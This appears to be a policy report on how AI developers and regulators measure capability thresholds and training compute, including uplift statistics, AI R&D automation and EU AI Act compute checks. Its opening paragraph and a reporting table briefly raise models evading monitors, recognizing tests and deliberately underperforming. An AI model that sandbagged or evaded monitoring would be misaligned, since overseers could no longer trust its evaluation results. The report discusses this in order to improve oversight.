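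Evaluators can look for further evidence in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI gave METR this reasoning for Sol. The evidence is more useful if the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and METR credited OpenAI with not doing so. But METR says a traditional test before release cannot establish whether training is making models better at evading monitors, because evaluators would need deep access to internal systems. A developer reporting a low score should therefore explain how it checked that the model was trying.

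### What counts as "significant uplift"

Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with a model's help. Hong and colleagues saw too few successes to measure uplift precisely for each task, so after the trial they combined all five tasks in a statistical model. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI made success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They note that experts disagree on how much help for novices is meaningful.

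If a framework set its threshold at "significant uplift", the trial could support several findings:

| Meaning of "significant" | Did the models reach it? |
|---|---|
| A statistically significant difference in completing the core tasks | No (P = 0.759) |
| A statistically significant difference in growing cells | No for all participants (P = 0.059), but yes for those who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025) |
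| A best estimate of at least 1.2 times | Yes |
| A best estimate of at least 2 times | No |
| The interval does not rule out a doubling | Yes |
| The interval does not rule out a tripling | No |

If the logarithm of the uplift follows a bell curve, the interval implies roughly an 85 percent chance that the models helped at all, which agrees with the researchers' own figure of 85.5 percent. It also implies about a 13 percent chance that they at least doubled success. A developer that assumes a model has reached a capability level unless it can rule that out might act on a 13 percent chance, while one that requires positive evidence would not.

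The lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Interpreting a ratio also requires the base rate. The AI group's success rate in growing cells was 1.25 times the other group's, or about 13 more successes per 100 people. For the three core tasks together, the statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, but the base rate was only 6.6 percent, so the increase was about two successes per 100 people. Under a threshold based on the ratio alone, the second effect would count as larger.

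Developers are less tempted to choose a convenient cut-off if they set the cut-off before they see the results. Hong and colleagues changed the success criterion for virus production after the trial but before they learned which participants had used AI, so they could not have known which group the change would favor.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

The automation of AI research is the hardest level to measure, because the danger is a change in the pace of a whole company's work. Anthropic's test is a sustained doubling in the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so evidence has to come from inside the companies.

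One kind of evidence is the share of work that AI does. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, the company introduced its R&D Automation Index. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
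2. It organized them into 542 categories at different levels of detail.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the work.
4. A separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

The ratings follow Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" at AL4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 percent, and did none of the work fully autonomously. The reported share of automated work could therefore be 0, 26 or over 90 percent, depending on which rating counts as automation.

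Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky. Claude may overrate its own contribution or miss work that people did without writing it down. Human researchers could rate a random sample of the same tasks to measure how often they disagree with Claude.

Even a perfectly accurate index would not reveal whether progress had doubled. If the tasks have to follow one another, and AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the overall acceleration is:

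acceleration = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI speeds up tasks that take 26 percent of working time by a factor of ten and leaves the rest unchanged, the work overall goes only 1.3 times as fast. If it doubles the speed of tasks that take 90 percent of the time, the work overall goes about 1.8 times as fast. The share of tasks that AI speeds up can also differ from the share of time they take, since one difficult experiment may take longer than a hundred small fixes.

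Staff estimates are another possible measure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally faster. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey had problems with sample size and question framing.

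The most direct approach is to measure progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an eleven-week review of the company's internal data. Using an index that combines benchmark scores, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its broader estimate was about 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Both ranges include the threshold of 2.

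Several defensible choices could move the result across that threshold:

- **Which models to include.** Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).
- **Which earlier period to use.** METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an index now rises by 30 points a year, the acceleration is 2 times relative to a normal rate of 15 points, but 1.7 times relative to 18.
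- **Which tasks to measure.** The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, where progress may be faster than in the rest of research.
- **How much to attribute to AI.** METR estimates that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but considers this figure very uncertain.

The word "sustained" requires a forecast as well as a measurement. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

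The same report can therefore support different findings. Ajeya Cotra of METR and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, were both interpreting an estimate very close to the cut-off. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Cotra thought the acceleration threshold appeared to have been crossed already. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a separate company analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

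### Comparing a model with the most advanced ones

To compare a model with the most advanced ones, as the EU's systemic-risk class requires, a provider could adapt the capability profiles that Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed for modified models. Their distance counts any difference between two models, but a model that exceeds the leading one should not seem further from the class. An evaluator could add only the shortfalls:

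shortfall = sum of (leading score − model's score), counting only domains where the leading score is higher

If the leading model scores (5, 5, 6, 4) in four domains and another model scores (6, 4, 6, 3), the absolute differences between their scores add up to 3. The shortfall is 2, because it counts only the domains where the second model scores lower. A regulator would still have to decide how small a shortfall counts as matching the leading model.

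It would also have to fix the test conditions. A rival that scored 60 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness would nearly match Astra's 62.7 percent in that harness, but would seem far behind Astra's 99.9 percent under different conditions. A provider contesting its classification would have reason to present the second comparison.

A benchmark also stops being useful for measuring whether a model has reached a capability level once the leading models approach the maximum score. Astra's scores with no reasoning and with high effort differ by only 3 points in the Provider Adapter harness, but by almost 20 in the Standard harness. If a regulator used the Provider Adapter harness, a much weaker model could appear to match the leaders.

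### The minimum a finding should state

ARC Prize now reports both harnesses on its leaderboard, labels each condition and publishes its testing policy. A capability finding needs similar labels, along with enough information about the possible harm for an outsider to apply the legal definitions:

| What to state | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| The version tested, the date and any later training | To know whether the finding applies to the released model |
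| Whether safeguards were on | To separate capability from the risk that remains after protection |
| The harness, tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts | To compare the model with others |
| The task and its main differences from the real danger | To judge how far the result applies outside the test |
| The result, its uncertainty, the base rate and the treatment of cheating | To see whether another scoring method would change the answer |
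| Any signs that the model recognized the test or held back | To judge how far to trust a low score |
| The cut-off, when the developer set it and the framework version | To check the decision and compare it with later ones |
| Other evidence behind the judgement | To see how much depended on this test |
| Whom the model helps, to do what, with how much human oversight, and the likely scale of harm | To apply the EU's and the states' definitions |

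A developer could report all this briefly, as in the following hypothetical example. The developer tested the final version of its model on 3 March with safeguards off, ordinary web tools, the highest reasoning effort and unlimited questions. Novices attempted a harmless procedure that resembles making a known chemical weapon but leaves out obtaining the ingredients. Of the 100 who used the model, 24 completed it, compared with 12 of the 100 who did not. The uplift was 2 times, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.1 to 3.8, and reviewers found no cheating or signs of deliberate underperformance. The developer had set a cut-off of 1.5 in January under version 2 of its framework. Because the interval extends below that cut-off and the developer had no other laboratory evidence, it treats the level as reached but does not claim to have established it. It considers the help expert-level and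 believes that a person using it could kill about 200 people.

Without knowing the company's name for the capability level, an EU official could classify this finding under CBRN risk, and a California official could compare it with the state's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

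## How reports go wrong when categories do not match

A report can be wrong even if the developer's records are accurate, because someone has to re-sort the entries from the company's categories into the regulator's. Mistakes in doing so leave recognizable traces in the data. Deliberately choosing a favorable interpretation leaves some of the same traces, so a regulator who finds one still has to work out the cause.

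### Six errors that need no bad intent

An item that fits no existing class often ends up in the nearest one. Suppose a developer sorts its computing jobs into pre-training, post-training and evaluation. A team uses the evaluation software to run a model on a million programming problems, then trains the model on its best answers. The job keeps the label "evaluation", so whoever prepares the EU total leaves it out, even though generating private training data counts toward that total. A class that has grown too large is a sign of this error. If evaluation took 2 percent of the compute for three earlier models and 11 percent for this one, the class probably includes other work.

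Other items are left out of the report. Some developers add a stage between pre-training and post-training, and a template with boxes for only those two has no place for it. The pre-training and post-training teams may each assume that the other has included the work, and the reported stages then add up to less than the total calculated from hardware records. A capability report may have a blank where the developer's framework has no level for a risk, such as harmful manipulation. Readers can easily take the blank to mean that the developer looked for the risk and found none.

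Double counting inflates the total. If a data team reports 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP for generating synthetic text, and the pre-training team has already included that work in its own 9.2 × 10^24, the sum is 1.06 × 10^25. That is above the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the developer files a notification it was not required to file. Signs of double counting include the same figure on two lines and a total larger than the chips could have produced in the time available.

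Errors in units usually change a figure by a recognizable factor. Chip engineers often count multiply-accumulate operations, each of which is one multiplication and one addition. A log with 6 × 10^24 of these represents 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a developer that copies the number without doubling it will wrongly conclude that its training compute is below the EU threshold. If two estimates differ by a factor of almost exactly 2, 1,000 or 86,400 (the number of seconds in a day), someone has probably confused the units. A figure can also be assigned to the wrong model, as when Notebookcheck attributed the chip-hours for three Llama models to the largest one.

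A category can also keep its name while its contents change, as Anthropic's threshold for AI research did. This produces a jump in the data on the date of the change. The United States Environmental Protection Agency's report on toxic releases, *TRI National Analysis 2018* (2020), avoids this problem in its trend graphs by including only chemicals that companies had to report in every year shown.

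The last error is to state a rough conversion as an exact figure. A developer that has only chip-hours might assume that its H100 chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed and report 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, though the assumption is too rough to justify the second digit. If the developer's totals for several models all come to 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, it almost certainly reused the assumption instead of measuring the chips' speed in each run.

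Errors can also cancel out. A developer that omits 8 × 10^23 FLOP of training and counts 8 × 10^23 FLOP of synthetic data generation twice will report the right total. If it later corrects only one of the mistakes, its total becomes wrong.

### Choosing the favorable reading

Where the rules are ambiguous, a developer near a threshold can choose among several totals. Suppose 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP of its compute clearly counts toward the EU threshold, and three other items are debatable:

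| Debatable item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Running a reward model during reinforcement learning | 4 × 10^23 |
| Experiments that an automated system ran and learned from | 5 × 10^23 |
| Generating synthetic data that the developer published late in training | 7 × 10^23 |

Including or excluding each item gives eight possible totals, from 9.0 × 10^24 to 1.06 × 10^25. Five of them are below the threshold. The developer can report any of those five using only true numbers, and can defend each inclusion or exclusion separately.

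A reader cannot tell the motive from the report alone, because a developer with nothing to gain might also have excluded all three items. Inconsistent counting is better evidence. For example, a developer might exclude published data for a model near the threshold but include it for a model far above, or count reward models when it tells investors how much it spends on training but leave them out of its legal total. A counting method is also less suspicious if the developer wrote it down before training than if it revised the method after the first calculation came to 1.02 × 10^25.

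Choosing a favorable reading of a rule is not necessarily misconduct. If the rule has two reasonable meanings, a developer may honestly prefer the less burdensome one, and an official can disagree if the developer explains its choice. If the developer reports only the result, the official may not be able to tell which reading it used.

Regulators and statisticians in other fields have studied this problem with far more reporting organizations and better outside data. The cases they studied range from a survey, where companies had no reason to mislead, to a tax form, where many had a reason to.

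### A survey question with no duty attached

The US Census Bureau asks a sample of companies every two weeks whether they use AI. From September 2023 to October 2025, it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services", according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. In November 2025 it changed the wording to cover any business function. EIG, a think tank, reports that the share of companies answering yes rose from 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent in November.

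Most of the increase probably came from the new wording. The share had risen from 4.6 percent at the beginning of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, about 0.27 percentage points a month. At that rate it would have gained about half a point by November, but it gained 7.3 points. The old question left out uses such as writing marketing material or organizing tax information. After the change, the share stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December to May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

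Strategic reporting is unlikely to explain the jump, because answering yes creates no legal duty for a company and the jump coincides with the new question. The St. Louis Fed also attributes most of the differences among published adoption figures to measurement.

The unit of measurement also changes the result. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees. Official surveys could therefore support a claim that 10, 18 or 32 percent of American business used AI in late 2025.

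The Federal Reserve (2026) explains the change of wording in a note under its graph of the survey results. A graph of AI capability findings would need a similar note whenever a developer revised its levels. But the effect of a revision would be harder to estimate, because a developer may release only two or three major models under one version of its framework, while the Census survey had followed a fairly steady trend for almost two years.

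### Banks that assessed the same borrowers

Banks have to hold capital in proportion to the risk of their lending, and many large banks estimate much of that risk themselves. A bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default and how much of the loan it would then lose, and uses these estimates to calculate a risk weight. A lower risk weight means the bank needs less capital, so banks have a financial reason to estimate low.

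The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) tested how much these estimates varied. The committee, which sets international banking standards, gave 32 large banks the same list of real borrowers (46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies), with mostly hypothetical loans. Each bank assessed only borrowers to which it had some exposure, so that it would give the estimates it used in practice.

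The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky each one was. For many of the governments, the middle half of the banks' loss estimates spanned a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide.

The committee then calculated how each bank's capital ratio would change if it used the median risk weights. Suppose a bank has 10 units of capital and 100 units of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10 percent, and 40 of the 100 units come from these kinds of borrower. If its risk weights for them are 20 percent below the median, using the median raises the 40 units to 50 (40 ÷ 0.8). Its total rises to 110, and its capital ratio falls to 9.1 percent. For the real banks, also starting from 10 percent, the changes ranged from a fall of 2.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.8. The change was less than one point for 22 of the 32 banks.

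The study did not test for intent. Committee staff visited 12 of the banks and found ordinary explanations for some of the unusual estimates. Several banks had applied estimates from medium-sized companies to very large ones, which is the nearest-class error. Many had seen so few defaults among these borrowers that they relied on expert judgement. The rules also varied, because for some kinds of borrower national supervisors could choose whether a loan was in default after 90 days without payment or after as many as 180.

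The direction of the differences is some evidence against strategic reporting. Ten banks would have moved by more than one point, and eight of those had used unusually high risk weights, which required them to hold more capital. But this comparison cannot detect a bias that all the banks share, because the median would share it too. Distance from the median therefore doesn't establish whether a bank's risk weights are right, and the Basel Committee warns that an outlier is not necessarily wrong.

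A separate part of the study, covering more than 100 banks, found that up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in what the banks held. A regulator who compares only headline figures could therefore mistake a real difference for a reporting error. The same mistake is possible with AI developers, because they train models of very different sizes.

Developers probably agree more on how models rank in capability than on which capability level each has reached. Two developers might agree that one model is more dangerous than another but disagree about whether either has reached the High level. A regulator could then rely more on how developers rank the models than on the levels they assign.

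The Basel method also needs relatively few participants, which suits AI, but it needs cases that the participants have in common. Banks lend to the same governments, whereas each AI developer reports on models that only it can fully examine.

### French companies with 49 employees

French companies take on several duties when they reach 50 employees, including sharing profits with staff and setting up an elected works council to represent them. Many companies declare 48 or 49 employees in their tax returns, and far fewer declare 50. Economists took this to mean that companies were staying small to avoid the duties, and one study estimated that the rules cost 3.4 percent of French GDP.

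*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared the tax returns with social security records. Employers file these records for every worker, usually with payroll software, and can be fined heavily for errors. The cluster of companies at 49 employees in the tax returns did not appear in the social security records. The companies had grown past 50 employees but declared fewer on their tax returns.

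To separate under-reporting from a difference in definitions, the researchers used the payroll data to recalculate the figure required on the tax form, the average number of employees at the end of each quarter. The recalculated figure still matched the reported one for only 10 to 20 percent of companies. Most of the differences were small and probably innocent. The full paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), reports that the figures differed by no more than one employee in about half of companies with 30 to 70 workers. Companies with 35 employees made such errors too, although they had nothing to gain from them. They may have rounded differently, kept poor records or left out trainees.

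The researchers then looked for patterns that carelessness would not produce:

| Pattern | What random error would produce | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Share of companies that under-report | No jump at 50 employees | A rise from about 50 to 70 percent near the threshold |
| Companies that under-report by a fixed number | No particular company size stands out | Peaks wherever the declared figure comes to 49 |
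| Companies that over-report by a fixed number | A peak just below 49, if the tax returns were right and the payroll data were inaccurate | No peak |

A company with 53 employees was unusually likely to under-report by four, and one with 56 by seven, either of which gives a reported count of 49. The pattern was still visible among companies that under-reported by more than 20. If about half of companies under-report by accident, very roughly another 20 in every 100 companies just past the threshold under-reported because of the threshold.

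Even near the threshold, some companies probably made honest mistakes. Those that declared 50 employees were more likely to have a works council than those that declared 49, but less likely than those that declared 51. The researchers suggest that some managers thought the duty began at 51.

The declared figure also affected what companies did. The share of companies with a works council rose from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared figure passed 49, but barely changed when the number of full-time equivalent employees, the law's measure, reached 50. Under-reporting carried little risk because the declared figure did not affect a company's taxes and inspectors had no reason to check it. It was also usually the only public figure available to a union looking for companies without a council.

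AI developers are in a similar position, since the compute totals they report determine whether they have duties, and outsiders rarely have another figure. If many developers reported totals just below 10^25 FLOP, an analyst could repeat the economists' mistake and conclude that the AI Act had held back training when it had only changed how developers counted compute.

The statistical method is less useful for AI because it needs many companies of every size. Suppose ten models have totals between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, spread at random on a logarithmic scale. Four or more would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 about 6 percent of the time by chance, so such a cluster would be only weak evidence of strategic reporting. The reported totals could also be accurate, because a developer can lawfully plan a smaller training run to stay below the threshold. The payroll records ruled out that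 explanation in France, but there is no comparable record of the compute used to train each AI model.

### Toxic releases and air monitors

American industrial sites report to the EPA how many pounds of listed chemicals they release each year. As with training compute, a site must report only above a set threshold, and it does the calculation itself. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's own monitors and found that large drops in reported emissions did not always match drops in the readings.

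The reports and the monitors measure different things, however. A report covers one site's releases over a year, while a monitor measures the concentration in the air, which also depends on the wind and other sources nearby. The researchers therefore added a test based on the first digit of each number. Under a pattern known as Benford's law, the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is:

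share = log₁₀(1 + 1 ÷ d)

About 30 percent of the numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. This pattern often appears in quantities that range from very small to very large, and converting pounds to kilograms does not change it. If fewer of the monitor readings for a chemical began with each higher digit, the researchers expected the companies' reports to show a similar pattern, but the reports for lead and nitric acid did not.

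De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that sites were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. But the test cannot show whether a site lied or guessed, because a site that honestly estimates its releases at "about 500 pounds" every year also produces too many fives. NACWA, an association of American wastewater utilities, points out that the rules allow estimates without monitoring, and that similar sites can report very different amounts because their methods differ. Heavy regulation could give a site reason both to under-report and to measure more carefully.

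Later research produced more favorable results. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that the lead figures had become more reliable. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) tested reports from 7,684 sites in areas with flood disasters and found no widespread errors or manipulation. That study combined all the chemicals, however, so it could easily have missed a problem limited to lead. It also mistakenly places a deviation of 0.00345 within a range that ends at 0.0006; the intended limit was probably 0.006.

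Benford's law is useless for checking training compute. The test needs hundreds of numbers of very different sizes, and a developer may calculate only a few totals a year, most of them close together. Outside measurements would be more useful, but no public instrument records how many operations were used to train a particular model.

Enforcement of AI reporting rules may also resemble enforcement of toxic-release reporting. *Validity and Self-Reported Data*, a book chapter on checking such data, reports that the EPA brings few cases over inaccurate toxic-release figures. Its cases often concern sites that filed no report. A missing report is easier to find than a wrong one if the regulator knows who should have filed. With AI, the regulator may not know, because a developer that mistakenly counts itself below the threshold also files nothing.

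### Disagreements about AI models

Some public disagreements about AI models outside formal compute filings involve the same errors. Sam Altman's remark that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High presented an uncertain finding as definite, which made the model sound more capable and more dangerous. A company's incentives can differ between a public announcement, where it may want to impress customers, and a legal filing, where a higher level can bring more duties.

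The European Commission's high estimate for what appears to be Llama 3.2 1B may contain a different kind of error. The Commission had nothing to gain from a higher figure, so the most likely explanation is that it unintentionally used chip-hours that did not match the training of that one model.

Motives are harder to judge in the disagreement between Ajeya Cotra and Sam McCandlish over whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for AI research. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but METR's range is wide enough to give an impartial reader reason for doubt too. One test will be whether Anthropic requires evidence as strong in its own analysis as it did for Opus 4.6 in February.

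The public may not find out about corrections to compute figures, because the totals used for legal thresholds are rarely published. If a developer finds that it left out 8 × 10^23 FLOP and corrects its records, outsiders will learn of it only if the developer or a regulator tells them. Changes to capability findings are easier to notice, at least where the law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and risk summaries.

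## Checking a developer's report

A regulator that checks compute reports must determine whether a developer declared the right total and whether anyone has trained a model above the threshold without declaring it. To check a declared total, the regulator can start from the developer's figure and records. There is no filing for an undeclared model, so the regulator must look for companies that could have trained one.

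Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of them has an independent technical way to verify those figures. Regulators can still use indirect checks, most of which Erben and colleagues discuss in their study for the Joint Research Centre:

| Check | Evidence | What it could detect | What it exposes |
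|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two estimates | Chips, hours and utilisation; parameters and tokens | An error of more than 10 times; usually nothing below 2 times | The model's design and data size, to the regulator |
| Electricity use | Metered energy during training | An error of about 3 times, or less if utilisation is known | Little that EU providers do not already document |
| Cloud or cluster records | Chip-hours, network use and power | A total larger than the machines could have produced | The developer's capacity and training schedule |
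| Test performance | Benchmark scores | A very large error, with many false alarms | Nothing, if the model is public |
| Register of large clusters | Owners, sizes and locations | Companies able to train a large model | The location and size of data centers |
| Customer checks | Identity, owners, purpose and chip-hours | Customers who use enough compute for a large model | The customer's identity and usage |
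| Whistleblower reports | What employees know | An error of any size, if someone notices it | Whatever the employee discloses |

### Is the declared total right?

The easiest check is to compare the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for the same model. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, but Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. If the gap is between two and ten times, the regulator can ask for the inputs and look for a mistake, such as the wrong peak speed.

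This check is weakest near a threshold. If the two methods give 7 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the results differ by a factor of only 1.7, but the EU threshold lies between them. The comparison also tests only whether the developer's figures agree with one another. To confirm the figures directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

Electricity use can provide a third estimate of training compute. Suppose each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Training with 10^25 FLOP then takes about 9.7 gigawatt-hours. If a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP but its meters show 20 gigawatt-hours, the chips probably completed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

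Utilisation usually ranges from 20 to 60 percent, so this estimate is uncertain by a factor of three if the power draw stays the same. But even at 20 percent, the chips in this example would have completed about 10^25 FLOP, so the developer would have to show that some of the electricity went to other work. EU providers must already document the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The check is circular if a provider calculated its energy figure from its compute figure, so the regulator should ask for meter readings.

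Cloud companies keep records of chips, hours and network use for billing. These records give an upper limit on the compute a customer could have used for training, so they are more useful for clearing a developer than for proving an error. A customer that rented 4 million H100 hours could have completed at most about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP on those machines at 60 percent utilisation. A customer that rented 30 million hours could have completed 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, but the bill does not show whether the compute went to one model or several.

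Software can help identify which jobs were training. Ansari cites a classifier that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power and network traffic. That figure comes from cooperative cloud environments and can mislead when training jobs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time for both kinds of job, it will correctly flag 95 jobs and wrongly flag 495, so only about one in six flagged jobs will be training.

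The EU would also struggle to obtain cloud records, because about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe. The records are less independent if the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for the data and submit it as proof of compliance.

Regulators can also check whether a model performs unusually well for its declared compute. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships between training compute and performance, so an official could roughly estimate a model's compute from its test scores. The check needs no confidential information if the model is public, and Erben and colleagues suggest it for spot checks of models whose declared compute is well below the threshold.

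A surprisingly good score gives the regulator a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence that the declared compute total is wrong, because better methods can produce the same result as more compute. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of AI progress, a new model can match a year-old one with a third of the compute. Distillation can create a much larger gap in compute between models with similar scores, as with DistilBERT and its teacher.

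### Has anyone failed to declare a model?

A regulator could use a register of large computing clusters to identify who is able to train a model above a threshold. It could compile the register from public announcements, mandatory disclosures by owners, records of chip sales and, more intrusively, satellite images. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips.

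That limit would be much too high for the EU. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of that size completes 10^25 FLOP in about three days. About 2,900 H100 chips could do this in 100 days, so an EU register would have to include clusters about one thirty-fifth the size. It would then cover many more owners, including companies and laboratories that use their chips for scientific computing.

A register would add little about the largest developers. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips, which could complete 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours at 40 percent utilisation, so regulators already know Meta can pass the threshold. A register would be more useful for finding a company that regulators had never considered, but regulators would still have to ask what the company had trained.

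Cloud companies could help by checking their customers' identities, owners and reasons for using large amounts of compute, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to also track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A warning at half the EU threshold would come after about 3.5 million H100 hours at 40 percent utilisation. A company that only runs a popular chatbot might also use that many hours, so a warning would have to prompt an inquiry rather than a penalty.

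The EU has a simpler starting point because its rules apply to models on the European market wherever developers trained them. Officials can list those models, test the most capable and contact any provider that has not notified. A missing public document can also help them decide which companies to question. In August 2026, the Commission sent copyright requests to companies that had not published summaries of their training data or had not responded to informal inquiries, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Training compute has no similar public document, so nobody can spot a missing figure in the same way.

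Employees may know about a model or dataset that no outside check would reveal. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The AI Act also applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches.

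An employee can report an error only if they recognize it. An engineer who generated synthetic data that was later discarded may not know that the legal team left it out of the compute total, and the legal team may not know that the data existed. A developer could make such errors easier to find by showing each team how its work was classified in the final total.

Companies that build on a model may notice problems such as missing technical documentation. Their complaint doesn't establish a breach, but according to Mondaq, a well-supported one can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry.

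### What perfect logs cannot settle

An auditor with a complete and accurate log of every chip a developer used would agree with the developer on every operation, but they could still disagree about whether the hypothetical model with four totals exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The total is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP if it includes only the compute used to generate the synthetic data that the developer kept, and 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP if it also includes the compute for the discarded data. The log shows that the developer generated both, but not whether the law counts the discarded data.

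The auditor therefore needs the developer's mapping, a document that assigns each kind of job to a legal category and gives the reason. For this model, it might look as follows, with an extra line for testing:

| Label in the log | FLOP | Developer's treatment | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 7.2 × 10^24 | Counts, because it updates parameters | Active parameters and tokens processed |
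| Reinforcement learning updates | 1.2 × 10^24 | Counts, because it updates parameters | Restarted jobs and work on other clusters |
| Inference for reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^23 | Counts, because it produces training attempts | Attempts that the developer did not use |
| Data generation | 2 × 10^24 | Counts, because the data are private | Discarded samples |
| Evaluation | 3 × 10^23 | Excluded as purely diagnostic | Whether anyone trained on the outputs |

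The auditor can test the mapping by sampling. For the evaluation line, they could choose 60 jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. If none of the 60 produced training data, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the compute in that line is misclassified. This is at most 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, too little to affect most findings.

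Sampling works because the auditor and the developer agree that outputs used for training do not belong under "evaluation". It cannot settle questions on which the rule is unclear, such as whether compute used to run a reward model counts. In those cases, the auditor should report the total under each reading and leave the choice to the Commission or, if necessary, the Court of Justice.

Some records may also belong to other companies. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a training dataset that researchers created with 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute use is unknown. If a provider bought a private dataset made this way, the auditor would have to estimate how much compute went into it, even if the provider's own logs were perfect.

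### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can therefore ask for the compute estimate, the job logs and the mapping. In each request, the Commission must state the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.

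The Commission can also examine the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may request access to the source code, the parameters and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can ask for all the access the provider's employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

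With this access, evaluators could count the model's parameters themselves and verify one of the two inputs to the architecture-based estimate. They would still have to rely on training records for the other, the number of tokens. The regulation does not specifically mention the training clusters, but its list of possible kinds of access is not exhaustive.

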